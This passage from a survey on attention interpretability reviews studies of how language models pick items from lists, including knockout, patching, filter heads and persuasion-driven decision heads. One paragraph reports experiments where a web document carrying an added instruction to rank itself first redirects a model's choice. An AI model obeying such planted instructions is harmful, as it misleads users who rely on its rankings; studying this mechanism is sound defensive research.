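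In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, with two to four options each. They blocked links in windows of nine layers and moved the window through the network. Blocking the answer position's attention to the correct option in the middle and later layers clearly lowered the probability of the answer. Blocking its attention to the question itself had little effect. When they blocked an incorrect option, the probability of the correct answer rose, which they attribute to the task becoming easier with one option fewer. (A rise like this is no evidence that the model compares the options, because removing one competitor can help the others even if the model scores each option separately.)

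The result shows that the answer depends on attention to the option, but not necessarily to its content. Kim and colleagues count the label as part of the option, as in "(A) Wear jacket", so blocking the option also hides its letter from the answer position. That alone may make the model less likely to write that letter. Blocking the label and the text separately would show which of the two matters.

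Restricting the experiment to correct answers also makes it impossible to tell whether the pattern follows the right option or the one the model chooses. For two of their five tasks, Kim and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on questions that the model got wrong. Information about the wrong option reached the answer position by much the same route as information about the correct option did when the model answered correctly, which suggests that the pattern follows the model's choice. The errors seemed to arise earlier, when the model combined information from different video frames.

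They also tested their findings together by keeping only the 42% of attention links in the main model that the knockout experiments had identified as important. Accuracy on a set of video questions was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the full model and 40.1% when they kept the same number of random links. Showing that a set of links can sustain the model's accuracy with all the others switched off is much better evidence than a chart of large attention weights.

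### Activation patching

Knockout tests a link, and activation patching tests the information stored at a position. Patching needs two prompts that differ in one relevant detail. In the spoon prompt, answer B reads "metal draws away body heat faster". Changing "faster" to "slower" makes B wrong and keeps every token in the same place.

The analyst runs both prompts and saves the internal states. They then run the "slower" prompt again, but at one position in one layer they insert the saved state from the "faster" run. The model continues from there as usual. If the gap between the logits of "B" and "A" is 2.0 in the "faster" run, −1.0 in the "slower" run and 0.8 in the patched run, the inserted state has restored

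$$\frac{0.8-(-1.0)}{2.0-(-1.0)}=0.6$$

or 60% of the difference. (These numbers are invented.)

Repeating this for every layer shows when the information moves. Inserting the changed word's state before the first layer restores the whole difference, because the prompts differ only in that word. Inserting it after the last layer restores nothing, because no later head can carry it to the answer position. In between, the effect drops at the layers where B's content leaves that word. The content may go straight to the answer position or first to other tokens, such as the end of answer B or the closing request, and patching those positions can distinguish these routes.

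Patching can also separate the effect of where a head attends from the effect of what it copies from there. The analyst can insert only the attention weights from the "faster" run and leave the value vectors unchanged. If the model still doesn't choose B, the difference in attention wasn't enough to produce the choice. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether the model chose B because of where it attended.

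The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting the "faster" state into the "slower" run tests whether that state is enough to restore the choice of B. The reverse patch tests whether the choice depends on that state. The two results can differ if the model stores the same information in two places, because either copy may be enough on its own, so replacing one may not change the choice.

### Moving attention without moving the output

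Another approach is to increase attention to some tokens and see whether the output changes. Dangal and Shakya did this with four language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026). They added a constant to the matching scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer. With the largest constant, 2.0, they report that average attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. If these tokens help a model keep track of context, as some researchers believe, the extra attention should have improved its predictions.

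Performance didn't improve significantly in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and it got worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, though Dangal and Shakya ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses at long ones roughly canceled out. They conclude that average attention largely describes what a model does and doesn't control it.

This warning is useful, but the evidence for it has problems. The paper checked the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. Even at five positions, it isn't clear what was measured. The starting value for function words in OPT-1.3B is 0.0113, which is also the average for all tokens at that distance in an earlier experiment by the same researchers. Adding a constant of 2.0 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to any other token,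 so an increase of only 16% is surprisingly small unless the function words already had most of the attention.

Dangal and Shakya's other main argument is based on a task that resembles choosing from a list. The prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. Attention falls off faster with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so its lower accuracy is what attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya regard the gap as the opposite. The better evidence for their view is that both models became more accurate at longer distances, even though attention to distant tokens was much weaker. This evidence is also uncertain, because changing the distance changed the spacing between the facts.

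The experiment is also weak evidence about attention to items. Every item in an ordinary list contains articles, prepositions and punctuation, so boosting attention to all such tokens would strengthen every item at once. Boosting content words can have a clear effect. Deiseroth and colleagues, whose AtMan method changes the attention scores of single tokens, used a prompt whose continuation depended on the words "soccer" and "math", and could steer the model toward either topic by amplifying or suppressing the corresponding word. The two studies are compatible if a model's output depends on attention to some tokens and hardly at all on attention to others. That would also explain why an average over all heads is a poor guide.

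The corresponding experiment for a choice among items would add a constant only to the attention scores between the answer position and one item, and increase it in small steps. If the probability of choosing that item rises steadily wherever the item is in the list, attention to it affects the choice. If the attention weights change but the probability doesn't, a high attention share is weak evidence of why that model chose the item.

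### What interventions can miss

A knockout may have little effect even if the blocked link normally matters, because other heads can compensate. Suppose one head raises the logit of "B" by 1.0 relative to the other letters, and a head in a later layer adds 0.2. Blocking the first head removes its output from the residual stream, which causes the later head to add 0.9 instead. The total falls by only 0.3, from 1.2 to 0.9. To measure the first head's own effect, the analyst can hold the later head's output at its value from the normal run during the knockout. The total then falls by 1.0. Both figures are useful, since 0.3 is how much the model as a whole depends on the head and 1.0 is what the head itself normally adds. The same problem arises in studies that switch off individual heads, including heads that pick items from lists.

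Kim and colleagues found that blocking links in only one layer at a time barely changed the probability of the answer, while blocking them in windows of five or more layers caused large drops. The network may have compensated for the narrower block by routing the information through other layers, or heads in the neighboring layers may have been carrying the same information all along. In either case, seeing little effect from blocking one layer is poor evidence that a link is unimportant. Wide windows are less precise. Nine layers are more than a quarter of a 32-layer network, so a large drop shows only roughly which layers matter.

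Interventions can also have too large an effect, because they put the model into states it never encountered in training. Serrano and Smith therefore rescaled the remaining weights after removing one, since the averaged vector would otherwise have been shorter than any the classifier had learned to handle. Masking in a transformer rescales the weights automatically, but the resulting mixture may still be unusual. In Kim and colleagues' tests, keeping a random 58% of the links in VideoLLaMA3-7B reduced accuracy from 55.2% to 22.2%, whereas keeping the same number of selected links raised it slightly. Some of the damage from any large knockout may therefore not depend on which links were blocked. A fair control blocks the same number of links to an irrelevant text of similar length and position.

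Weakening attention to a token instead of blocking it can reduce this problem. Deiseroth and colleagues multiplied a token's matching scores by 0.1 and found that this worked better than masking. In the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the model's loss on the next word, "fries", was 1.72, and suppressing "burgers" produced the highest score of any token, 14.2. But multiplying by 0.1 moves every matching score toward zero, so it lowers a token's weight only where the matching score was positive. In a head where the matching score was −5, the new score is −0.5 and the token gets more attention.

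Lists often contain redundant information, and testing one item at a time can miss the influence of redundant items. If two documents both contain the answer, a model may use both but do almost as well when either one is removed. For example, the probability of the right answer might be 0.90 with both documents, 0.88 without the first, 0.87 without the second and 0.30 without either. Testing each document separately would suggest that neither matters. Serrano and Smith suspected this was one reason removing the top sentence so rarely changed the predicted class, since several sentences in a post can reveal that it is about sports. Deiseroth and colleagues address redundancy by suppressing tokens with similar vectors together. With a list, the analyst can group documents that support the same answer and block each group together.

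## Which attention heads pick an item out of a list?

Blocking every head in several layers at once can show that an answer depends on attention to an item, but not which heads selected it. More targeted experiments have found small groups of heads that select items from lists of objects and from multiple-choice options. These experiments provide some of the best evidence that attention can explain a choice. They also show that the model sometimes makes the selection earlier, while processing the items, and attention from the answer position only retrieves the result.

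### Moving a question to another list

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used short prompts, such as a list of a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, followed by a request for the fruit. In Llama-70B, which has 80 layers, they noticed heads in the middle layers whose attention from the answer position concentrated on the item that fit the question.

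If the query at the answer position holds the criterion ("is a fruit") and the keys hold what each item is, the same query should also make the head attend to the fruit in a different list. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They saved a head's query from a prompt with the fruit criterion and inserted it into a prompt where the criterion was "is a vehicle" and the list was, for example, a watch, an apple and a truck. The head had attended to the truck, but with the new query it attended to the apple.

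Changing one head's query was often not enough to change the answer, because the other heads still had their queries for vehicles. The researchers therefore ran an optimization over every head in the model to choose which queries to replace. It favored sets of heads that raised the target item's logit and lowered those of the other items, and it penalized large sets. It selected 79 filter heads, less than 2% of the total. Replacing the queries of all 79 made the fruit the most probable item in 86.3% of 512 pairs of prompts. The researchers call this proportion the causality score.

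Unlike the search for retrieval heads, this search selected heads by their effect on the answer, regardless of where they attended. Even so, the combined attention of the 79 heads went to the items that fit the question. When Sen Sharma and colleagues instead picked the 79 heads that attended most strongly to the right item, moving those heads' queries changed the answer less often. Choosing heads by attention weight is therefore a reasonable start, but it will include some that matter little and miss others that matter more.

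The researchers tested whether the query holds the criterion "fruit" or just the answer "peach". Either could make the patched head attend to the apple, because an apple resembles a peach more than a watch does. They therefore used source lists that contained no fruit, and the queries still worked in 80% of cases. They also added together the queries for two criteria, such as "fruit" and "vehicle". The sum picked out an item that met either criterion in 65% of cases.

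Besides the criterion, the queries hold a little information about the answer's position in the list. In some of the failures, the model chose the item in the same position as the answer in the source list. Averaging the query over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions raised the causality score by 7 to 10 points. The 0.863 figure includes this averaging.

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted the queries for "fruit" and also swapped the keys of the apple and an item that met neither criterion, such as the watch. The heads then attended to the watch, which became the most probable answer in 78.3% of cases. This is strong evidence that attention explains the model's choice, because the swap left the value vectors in place. The information available at each item stayed the same, and the answer changed because the heads took information from a different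 item.

### What happens without the filter heads

The researchers then blocked the heads' attention at the answer position, so that the heads could take information only from the prompt's start marker. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy before blocking was 100%. They repeated the search for heads for each task, so the number of heads varies by task.

| Task | Heads blocked | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
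|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item that fits | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the item that fits | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first item that fits | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last item that fits | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the items that fit | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether any item fits | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The example prompts have five or six items, so guessing among them would be right about 17 to 20% of the time. The 22.5% in the first row is close to that, as expected if the model could no longer identify the right item. The 0.4% in the second row is far below chance, so blocking those heads must do more than hide the right item. Perhaps it also stops the model from writing any of the listed letters.

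Random heads are a weak control because many may never attend to the items. A better control is a set of 79 heads that earlier researchers had linked to recognizing the task in a prompt. These heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, and blocking them left accuracy at 88.3%.

The model hardly relies on the filter heads to count matching items or check whether any item matches. It must use some other mechanism, which the researchers did not identify. A trace of the filter heads could therefore be good evidence of how the model picked the one answer that mentions heat conduction, but poor evidence of how it counted the answers that mention it.

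The type of information matters too. The researchers had found 79 heads using kinds of objects as the criterion, and they then moved those heads' queries for other criteria.

| Criterion | Causality score |
|---|---|
| Kind of object | 0.863 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 |
| Word that rhymes with another | 0.041 |

The scores for landmarks and nationalities rose to 0.670 and 0.625 when the prompt began by telling the model to recall the relevant facts. This fits the idea that the keys must already contain the property in question. The heads play almost no role in rhymes, even though the test again used prompts that the model answered correctly. So if the filter heads don't attend to an item, the model may still have chosen it in some other way.

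Within these limits the result is fairly general. Scores stayed close to 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list. Three other models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, had filter heads that scored between 0.82 and 0.86 on kinds of objects. But all four models come from the Llama and Gemma families. The items are also names of a few tokens, which are much easier to match with a criterion than a long answer or a document.

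### Marking the items when the question comes first

In the prompts discussed so far, the question follows the list, so the model has to match the items to the criterion after reading the list. If the question comes first, the model can check each item while reading it.

The filter heads lose most of their influence when the question comes first. This doesn't show in Llama-70B's answers, which named the right object in 99.3% of prompts in either order. In Gemma-27B, the causality score fell from 0.824 when both prompts had the question last to 0.055 when both had it first. In Llama-70B, however, queries from question-first prompts still worked in 39.8% of question-last prompts, so they contain at least part of the criterion.

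Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model marks each item as a match or a non-match and stores the mark in the item's own vectors. They tried to remove the marks by replacing the internal states at each item with states from a neutral text containing the same word. Accuracy in Llama-70B fell to 46.1% when the question came before the list, but only to 96.1% when it came after. Because 46.1% is well above guessing, the marks are probably not the only source of the answer.

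A more decisive experiment planted a mark on the wrong item. Suppose the list contains a peach, a bus, a violin and a shirt.

1. Run the list with the question "Which one is a musical instrument?" and save the internal states at "violin" in every layer. They should contain a mark, because the violin matches.
2. For each of the other items, save its states from a run with a question that it does not match. These states should contain no mark.
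3. Run the list with a question about vehicles, but insert all the saved states at the items.
4. In the same run, replace the state at the last two tokens, in one layer, with the state from a run that asks for the fruit.

The model now has a question about vehicles, a trace of a question about fruit and a mark on the violin. When the question came first and step 4 was done in an early or middle layer, the model consistently chose the violin, which neither question asks for. In a late layer, step 4 copies the finished answer "peach". When the question came last, steps 1 to 3 made almost no difference, because the model had produced the saved states before it read any question.

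The spoon prompt puts its question first, so answer B's tokens may already hold a mark by the time the model reaches the answer position. A head that attends strongly from that position to B may be collecting this mark or checking B against the question. Attention knockout would not distinguish the two, because blocking the link to B prevents both. To learn how the model evaluated B, an analyst would have to examine the earlier attention from B's tokens to the question and test it by replacing the states at B.

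Prompt order may also help explain why in-context re-ranking works. The documents come before the search query, so their representations can't contain information about it. At least some of the matching must therefore happen in the query's attention to the documents, which the method measures.

### Attention to the letter and attention to the answer

Multiple-choice prompts add a step because the model has to produce an item's letter instead of the item itself. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied this step in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes that study's main finding as a group of "correct letter heads", which attend from the answer position to the label of the right option and raise the logit of that letter. The study covered only one closed model and one benchmark, and the pattern held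 less well for labels other than A to D.

The same work also identified "content gatherers". *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) says these heads attend from the answer position to tokens near the end of the right option's text. The information they gather influences the queries of the correct letter heads, which then attend to the matching label. Lieberum and colleagues left open how the content gatherers find the right text.

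Suppose two heads give answer B in the spoon prompt an item attention share of 0.30. One puts 0.28 on the label "B" and 0.02 on the text, while the other puts 0.02 on the label and 0.28 on the last words of the text. These equal shares are evidence for different claims. If the first is a correct letter head, its attention results from a selection already made and indicates which letter the model is about to write. The second may help make the selection. A correct letter head could therefore predict the written choice very well without giving any evidence of why the model preferred B.

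An analyst should therefore report attention to the label and to the text separately, just as a knockout experiment should block them separately.

### Deciding on an item and finding its letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues located the step at which the answer letter becomes fixed at the answer position. They tested models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families on two standard benchmarks and on a very simple task whose prompt states that corn is yellow and then asks what color corn is. They gave a model the same question twice, with the right answer under different letters, and copied the state at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time.

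In Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, copying the state after layer 24 switched the answer to the letter from the other run, but copying it after earlier layers did not. With further patches, Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the attention heads of a few middle layers and not to the feed-forward networks. They also converted the state after each layer into logits, which the model itself does only after the last layer. The right letter became clearly more probable a couple of layers after the decisive layer, so later layers seem to amplify an existing choice.

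Their results with unusual labels suggest that choosing the letter is partly separate from choosing the option. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B and a small Qwen model sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the given labels only in a late layer.

All these patches were at the last token, so they could detect the choice only after it had reached that token. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for the choice earlier. They tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on school science questions with four options, always putting the question before the options. They mainly used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained here to predict the right option from a model's internal state.

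A probe at the line break after the last option could identify the right option from the middle layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At the tokens just before the letter, a probe could do this only in later layers. Wong and colleagues then shuffled the labels but left the texts in order, so that the second text might be labelled "D". Without retraining, the probe at the line break still identified the position of the right text but not its new letter, while near the answer the probe identified the new letter but not the position. The researchers conclude that the models first select an option by its content and then bind it to a letter.

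A probe shows only that information is present, so the researchers also ran patching experiments. A second kind of probe scored each option for correctness at the line break after its text. The researchers took one prompt with the right answer under, say, "A" and another with it under "B", and copied the scores from one prompt to the other. Copying each score to the option with the same letter recovered 75 to 87% of the difference in the logit of "A" between the two prompts in Llama, and 38 to 45% in Qwen. Copying each score to the option with the same text had an effect close to zero in three of the four tests and a negative effect in the other.

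Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that matching by text gives the right answer a score it already had, which should change nothing, while matching by letter gives a wrong answer the score of a right one. If so, the experiment is another planted mark, and both models followed it to some extent.

Copying the signal for the overall winner had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, and became effective only at the last token before the answer letter. The fact that the winner can be decoded early therefore doesn't prove that the model uses this summary of the whole list. The model may have a second copy elsewhere, or it may go back to the marks on the individual options when it answers. The second possibility fits the planted-mark results well, but Wong and colleagues did not intervene on attention heads, so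 their experiments can't show which heads would collect the marks.

### Persuasion that redirects a few heads

Sun and colleagues intervened on attention heads to study how persuasive text makes models give up right answers. Their prompts present a factual question, then either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a particular wrong answer, and finally four options. The passage led to wrong answers in 34% (Gemma-3 12B) to 63% (OLMo-2 7B) of the cases that the model otherwise got right. The experiments on heads used only cases where the model clearly switched to the answer the passage argued for.

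The researchers ran the persuasive prompt and replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from the neutral prompt. In Llama-3 8B, replacing the output of a single head in layer 17 raised the probability of the right answer by 47.3 percentage points on average. The next best head raised it by 12.0 points. The researchers call heads with such large effects decision heads and found one or two in each of four models.

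They then restored only the attention weights of these heads and left the value vectors as they were in the persuasive run.

| Model and layer of the head | Gain from restoring the whole output | Gain from restoring only the attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, layer 17 | 47.3 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma-3 12B, layer 29 | 65.7 points | 56.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, layer 18 | 36.4 points | 27.1 points |
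| Qwen3 4B, layer 24 (head 31) | 36.1 points | 28.2 points |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24 (head 29) | 28.4 points | 19.9 points |

Attention alone accounts for 70 to 89% of each head's effect. The researchers picked the heads and measured them on the same cases, which tends to inflate the gains, but selection alone is very unlikely to explain a lead as large as the one in Llama.

The decision heads attend mainly to the line break at the end of an option, not to its letter, so Sun and colleagues regard them as closer to content gatherers than to correct letter heads. An analyst who doesn't count the line break as part of the option would miss most of the relevant attention in these heads. The heads copy a code for one of the four options from the line break. The options were always labeled A to D in that order, so the code could represent either the letter or the place in the list.

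To find out what directs the heads, the researchers approximated the matching score between the answer position *t* and a token *j* as a product of three numbers:

$$\text{score}_{tj}\approx(u_q\cdot r_t)\;c\;(u_k\cdot r_j)$$

Here $r_t$ and $r_j$ are the vectors at the two positions, $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions fitted for each head, and $c$ is a constant. The first two factors are the same for every option and were positive in all test prompts, so the last factor, a single number at each option, determines which option gets the most attention. The approximation is rough. On average, 64 to 83% of its three highest-scoring tokens matched those of the real head.

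The researchers tested this number by removing it from the keys of all tokens and then adding it at the line break of one option. When they added eight standard deviations, the models chose that option in 56% (Llama) to 90% (Qwen) of the tests with factual questions. Each option was the target equally often, so an intervention with no effect would score 25%, as random directions did. Ordinary text would produce much smaller shifts, so the test shows that the number can control the choice but not how much it does so in normal use.

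Unlike the filter heads, whose queries hold the criterion, the decision heads distinguish the options by their keys. One would expect this if the model had marked the options while reading them, which it could do because the question comes first in these prompts. The number at each option may therefore be much the same thing as the match mark in Llama-70B, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

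Sun and colleagues also traced how the passage changes this number. They replaced the name of the promoted answer in the passage with a phrase like "a person" and kept the versions that restored the right answer. They then copied the outputs of earlier attention layers at the option tokens between the original and anonymous versions, which changed both the number and the answer. When they held the decision heads' attention fixed during the copying, the change in the answer mostly disappeared. When they copied only the changed attention weights into a fresh run, much of the change in the answer came back.

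This chain is more complete in some models than in others. Copying eight earlier heads from the original version into the anonymous one reproduced 72% of the passage's effect on the probability of the right answer in Llama, but only 12% in Gemma. Copying them from the anonymous version into the original removed 46% of the effect in Llama and 63% in Gemma.

The earlier heads attend from the options to the passage. So a persuasive passage can cause the wrong choice even if the answer position hardly attends to it, because the passage has already influenced the options' tokens.

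The pattern was similar when the candidates were four web documents, one of which contained an added instruction to rank it first. In Llama, the same head in layer 17 had the largest effect, and restoring its attention raised the probability of the original choice by 31.9 points. In Gemma, the decision head had a slightly smaller effect than a head one layer earlier.

In Llama and Gemma, the decision head attends to a new option whether the reason for switching is good evidence or a misleading argument, so its attention at the answer position doesn't distinguish the two. A further test used a prompt that lacked the information needed to answer, which made "cannot be determined" the right option, and a longer version that supplied the missing facts. Copying the decision head's output from the longer version into the shorter one switched the model to the newly supported answer in 44.6% of cases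 for Llama and 47.4% for Gemma, more than for any other head in either model. For Qwen's two decision heads, the rates were only 6.0% and 1.4%.

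## Does the model compare the items or judge each one alone?

The decision heads that Sun and colleagues found pick an option using a number stored at the end of each option's text. The model could have computed that number from the question and that option alone, or also from earlier options. Attention from the answer position looks the same in both cases, so an analyst has to study the information passing between the items to tell whether the model compared them.

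### Two routes to a choice

On the first route, the model uses earlier items when it processes later ones. In the spoon prompt, answers A and B contradict each other about whether metal is colder than wood. B's tokens can attend to A, so the model can register the contradiction while it processes B, and B's vectors then contain information that depends on A. On the second route, the model assesses each answer using only the question and that answer's own text. It first compares the assessments at the answer position, where it picks the best answer.

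| Observation or test | Later items read earlier ones | Each item assessed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the answer position to the items | yes | yes |
| Attention from B's tokens to A | substantial in some heads | no more than to irrelevant text |
| Replacing A with another answer | can change the assessment stored at B | leaves it unchanged |
| Blocking attention between items | can change the choice | leaves it unchanged |

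Only the last three rows distinguish between the routes, and the second of these is the weakest evidence. B's tokens may attend to A merely because the two items share a word or because A's first token is an attention sink.

The second route also allows the model to compare items at the answer position. Given the numbers 2, 5 and 8, attention heads there could collect all three, and later layers could work out the median without any number attending to another. So a lack of attention between items isn't evidence that the model judges each one alone.

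### What a single pass allows

The reward model in *You Only Judge Once* is a useful case because its design limits what it can compare. It scores all responses in one pass and computes each score from the vector at that response's last token, which under the causal mask depends only on the text up to that point:

$$r_i=g(x,\,y_1,\dots,y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th response and $r_i$ is its score. The first response's score can't depend on any other response, and only the last response's score can depend on all the others.

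In the median lists 2, 5, 8 and 2, 5, 1, only the third number changes, so $r_1$ and $r_2$ stay the same. But the median changes from 5 to 2, so the model must get at least one list wrong, just as if it scored each number separately. If the changed number comes first, as in 8, 2, 5 and 1, 2, 5, the other two scores can change and the model could get both right. A model that can attend only to earlier responses can therefore make some comparisons but not others, depending on the order.

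The paper also compares joint scoring with a model that scores each response in a separate pass. Averaged over six benchmarks, joint scoring reached 64.8% and separate scoring 54.0% with the Molmo2-4B model. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring did better on three of the six benchmarks. On the two benchmarks with four responses per question, joint scoring led by 7 to 11 points with both models. But its largest lead, 24 points with Molmo2-4B, came on a benchmark with only two responses per question.

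Joint scoring had higher averages, as expected if comparison helps, but the two versions also had different training objectives. The separate version learned from pairs of responses, while the joint version learned to give the best response in the prompt the highest score. About a third of the training examples had more than two responses, so the objectives differed in practice. Training the joint version with the same objective but no attention between responses would show how much of the gain comes from that attention.

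### Blocking attention between answers

Liang and colleagues studied a way to save computation by storing the keys and values from when a model wrote its answer and inserting them into the judge's prompt, so that the judge need not process the answer again. Judges often selected a different answer when they received these stored states. To find out why, the researchers had a judge process the whole prompt afresh but blocked the first route, so that no candidate answer could attend to an earlier one. This judge had never trained with that route blocked.

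Each prompt contained a question and four candidate answers. In the main experiments, Llama-3.2-3B wrote the candidates and judged them. The judge picked the best candidate and gave its own final answer to the question. Accuracy is measured on this final answer. Agreement is the share of questions on which the masked judge picked the same candidate as the ordinary judge.

| How the model wrote the answers | Order in the prompt | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, masked | Agreement |
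|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each after seeing the earlier ones | original | 45.09% | 43.79% | 28.76% |
| Each after seeing the earlier ones | shuffled | 44.44% | 45.10% | 32.03% |
| Independently | original | 49.02% | 48.37% | 22.22% |
| Independently | shuffled | 54.25% | 47.71% | 31.37% |

Two judges that picked at random would agree 25% of the time. Three of the ordinary accuracies match the study's figures for 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, so the masking test probably used the same questions. If so, an agreement of 25% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and all four results are close to chance. The drop in accuracy in the last row would amount to ten questions. Part of that drop may be noise, because an ordinary judge under the same description scored 51.63% in the main results.

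The mask still lets every answer attend to the question, and the judge attend to all four answers when it writes its selection. A judge that assessed each answer alone should therefore have made the same selections with the mask as without it. This judge's selections changed, which is good evidence that information passing between the answers influenced its choice.

The result is weaker evidence that the judge compared the answers. The judge had never processed a prompt under this mask, so the later answers' vectors may have been unusual enough to disrupt the selection. The stable accuracy is only partial evidence against this, because the judge could have found the final answer by working on the question itself or by copying it from any candidate that had it.

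Low agreement also has several possible causes. For example, if the masked judge always picked the first answer, it would agree with the ordinary judge only on questions where the ordinary judge also picked the first answer, which could easily be near 25% of them too. Counting how often each judge picks each position would reveal such a bias.

Many of the selections may also have been close to ties. The answers came from one model with the same instructions and little randomness, so they were probably often alike. Liang and colleagues describe a math problem on which two of the four answers were correct and used almost the same steps. The ordinary judge selected one of the two, and a judge with stored states selected the other. This counts as a failure under the agreement measure, although neither selection was better. A case in which the masked judge picked a better answer than the ordinary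 one would also count as a failure. So agreement measures how much a selection depends on attention between the answers, not how good the comparison was. Restricting the test to questions with exactly one correct candidate would remove the ties.

The study's attention charts don't settle whether the judge compares the answers or judges each one alone. Liang and colleagues report that stored states weaken "cross-candidate attention", but they measured item attention share, the attention each candidate receives from the first token of the judge's reply. This leaves open whether tokens in one answer attend to tokens in another.

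### Ranking documents that can't read one another

Training a ranking model under almost the same mask did not hurt its performance. In *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models*, Gupta, You and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Mistral-7B in the ordinary way to name the relevant document in a list. They found that in layers 16 to 21, document tokens attended mainly to their own document and to the instruction, which contained the search query, and only sparsely to other documents.

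Averaging over attention heads could hide a few heads that compare documents, so the stronger evidence comes from BlockRank, the method they built next. It lets a document's tokens attend only to that document and the instruction. It also gives every document the same position numbers, as if each were the only one in the prompt. A document's vectors therefore don't depend on the other documents or on its place in the list. A second copy of the query at the end of the prompt can attend to everything.

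On lists of 50 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, the ordinary fine-tuned model named the relevant passage in 28.7% of searches, and the model trained with the mask did so in 28.4%. BlockRank, which combines the mask with a training objective that rewards attention from the final query tokens to the relevant passage, reached 28.7%. With 500 passages, BlockRank still found the relevant passage in 28.7% of searches, while the ordinary model fell to about 26.7%. However, BlockRank ranked the 500 passages by attention in a middle layer instead of writing out its choice.

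Attention between documents is therefore unnecessary for this task, at least after training. The results also fit the idea that the model assesses each document while reading it. When Gupta and colleagues removed the query from the instruction, so that the documents' tokens could no longer attend to it, performance dropped noticeably. BlockRank prevents documents from attending to each other, but the query tokens at the end can still combine information from all of them, so the model could still compare documents at that point.

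### Training a model to compare

Li and colleagues tested whether the model compares items by using pairs of lists in which replacing one candidate reverses the right choice between two others. In one task the model must pick the tool with the median fee, and in the other it must pick the only tool whose function no other tool shares. For example, in a list of two translation tools and one tool that merges PDF files, the PDF tool is the right choice. If another PDF tool replaces one of the translation tools, the remaining translation tool becomes the right choice.

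The experiment used a 2-billion-parameter model in three ways. The joint version reads all candidates in one prompt, the separate version scores each candidate from its own prompt, and the third version encodes the candidates separately, then lets the encodings attend to one another in an added layer. A pair of lists counts as solved only if the model gets both right.

| Version | Training | Pairs solved, familiar kinds of input | Pairs solved, new kinds of input |
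|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | no special training | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Joint | ordinary decisions | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Joint | half ordinary, half comparison tasks | 99.3% | 81.0% |
| Added attention layer | ordinary decisions | 0% | 0% |
| Added attention layer | half ordinary, half comparison tasks | 8.6% | 0% |
| Separate | half ordinary, half comparison tasks | 0% | 0% |

The second row matters most for judges and rankers. After training on ordinary decisions, the joint version chose the right function for a request 93.41% of the time on one benchmark but solved almost none of the pairs. So a model can read every candidate in one prompt and choose well among them, yet still fail to make a simple comparison when the task requires one. The third row shows that the same architecture can learn to make these comparisons, and that most of this ability carries over to new number ranges and new tools.

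The added layer was much less successful. In one run with a lower learning rate, it solved 79.3% of the familiar pairs but only 3.3% of the new ones, so the layer can represent the relation without learning it in a way that transfers to new pairs. Li and colleagues also kept the candidates' encodings fixed and trained only the scoring module, with and without attention. The two versions differed in accuracy on these tasks by at most 0.4 percentage points.

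The layer brought no consistent gain on five benchmarks of ordinary decisions either. On one set of choices, the version with the added layer scored 62.20% and the best joint version 41.60%, but this is not evidence that letting candidates interact helps, because the separate version scored 62.60%. Much of the gap came from a video game in which every step offered the same seven actions and one of them was nearly always right. The separate version and the one with the added layer both picked that action in 89.5% of steps. The joint version never did, apparently because it favored certain answer letters.

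The added layer beat separate scoring by two to four points on yes-or-no decisions, but these decisions involve only one real candidate. On the largest benchmarks, the gain came from answering "yes" less often, which helped because "yes" was usually wrong.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most of the apparent conflict between the three studies comes from their choice of measure. Removing attention between items, or not adding it, had little effect on accuracy in BlockRank, in Li and colleagues' function choices, and in three of the four conditions with the masked judge. Only agreement with the original selections fell sharply, and only Liang and colleagues measured it. The two models in BlockRank had accuracies of 28.7% and 28.4%, but they could have named the same passage in anywhere from none to 99.7% of searches.

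Training probably explains some of the rest. BlockRank used the mask throughout fine-tuning and could learn to store everything it needed within each document, whereas the mask was applied to the judge only in the test. The tasks also differ, since a passage's relevance to a query depends little on the other passages, while a choice between near-identical answers can depend on very small differences. No study varied these factors separately. One could fine-tune a judge with the mask and measure how often it agrees with an ordinary judge, then compare that rate with the agreement between two ordinary judges trained from different random seeds.

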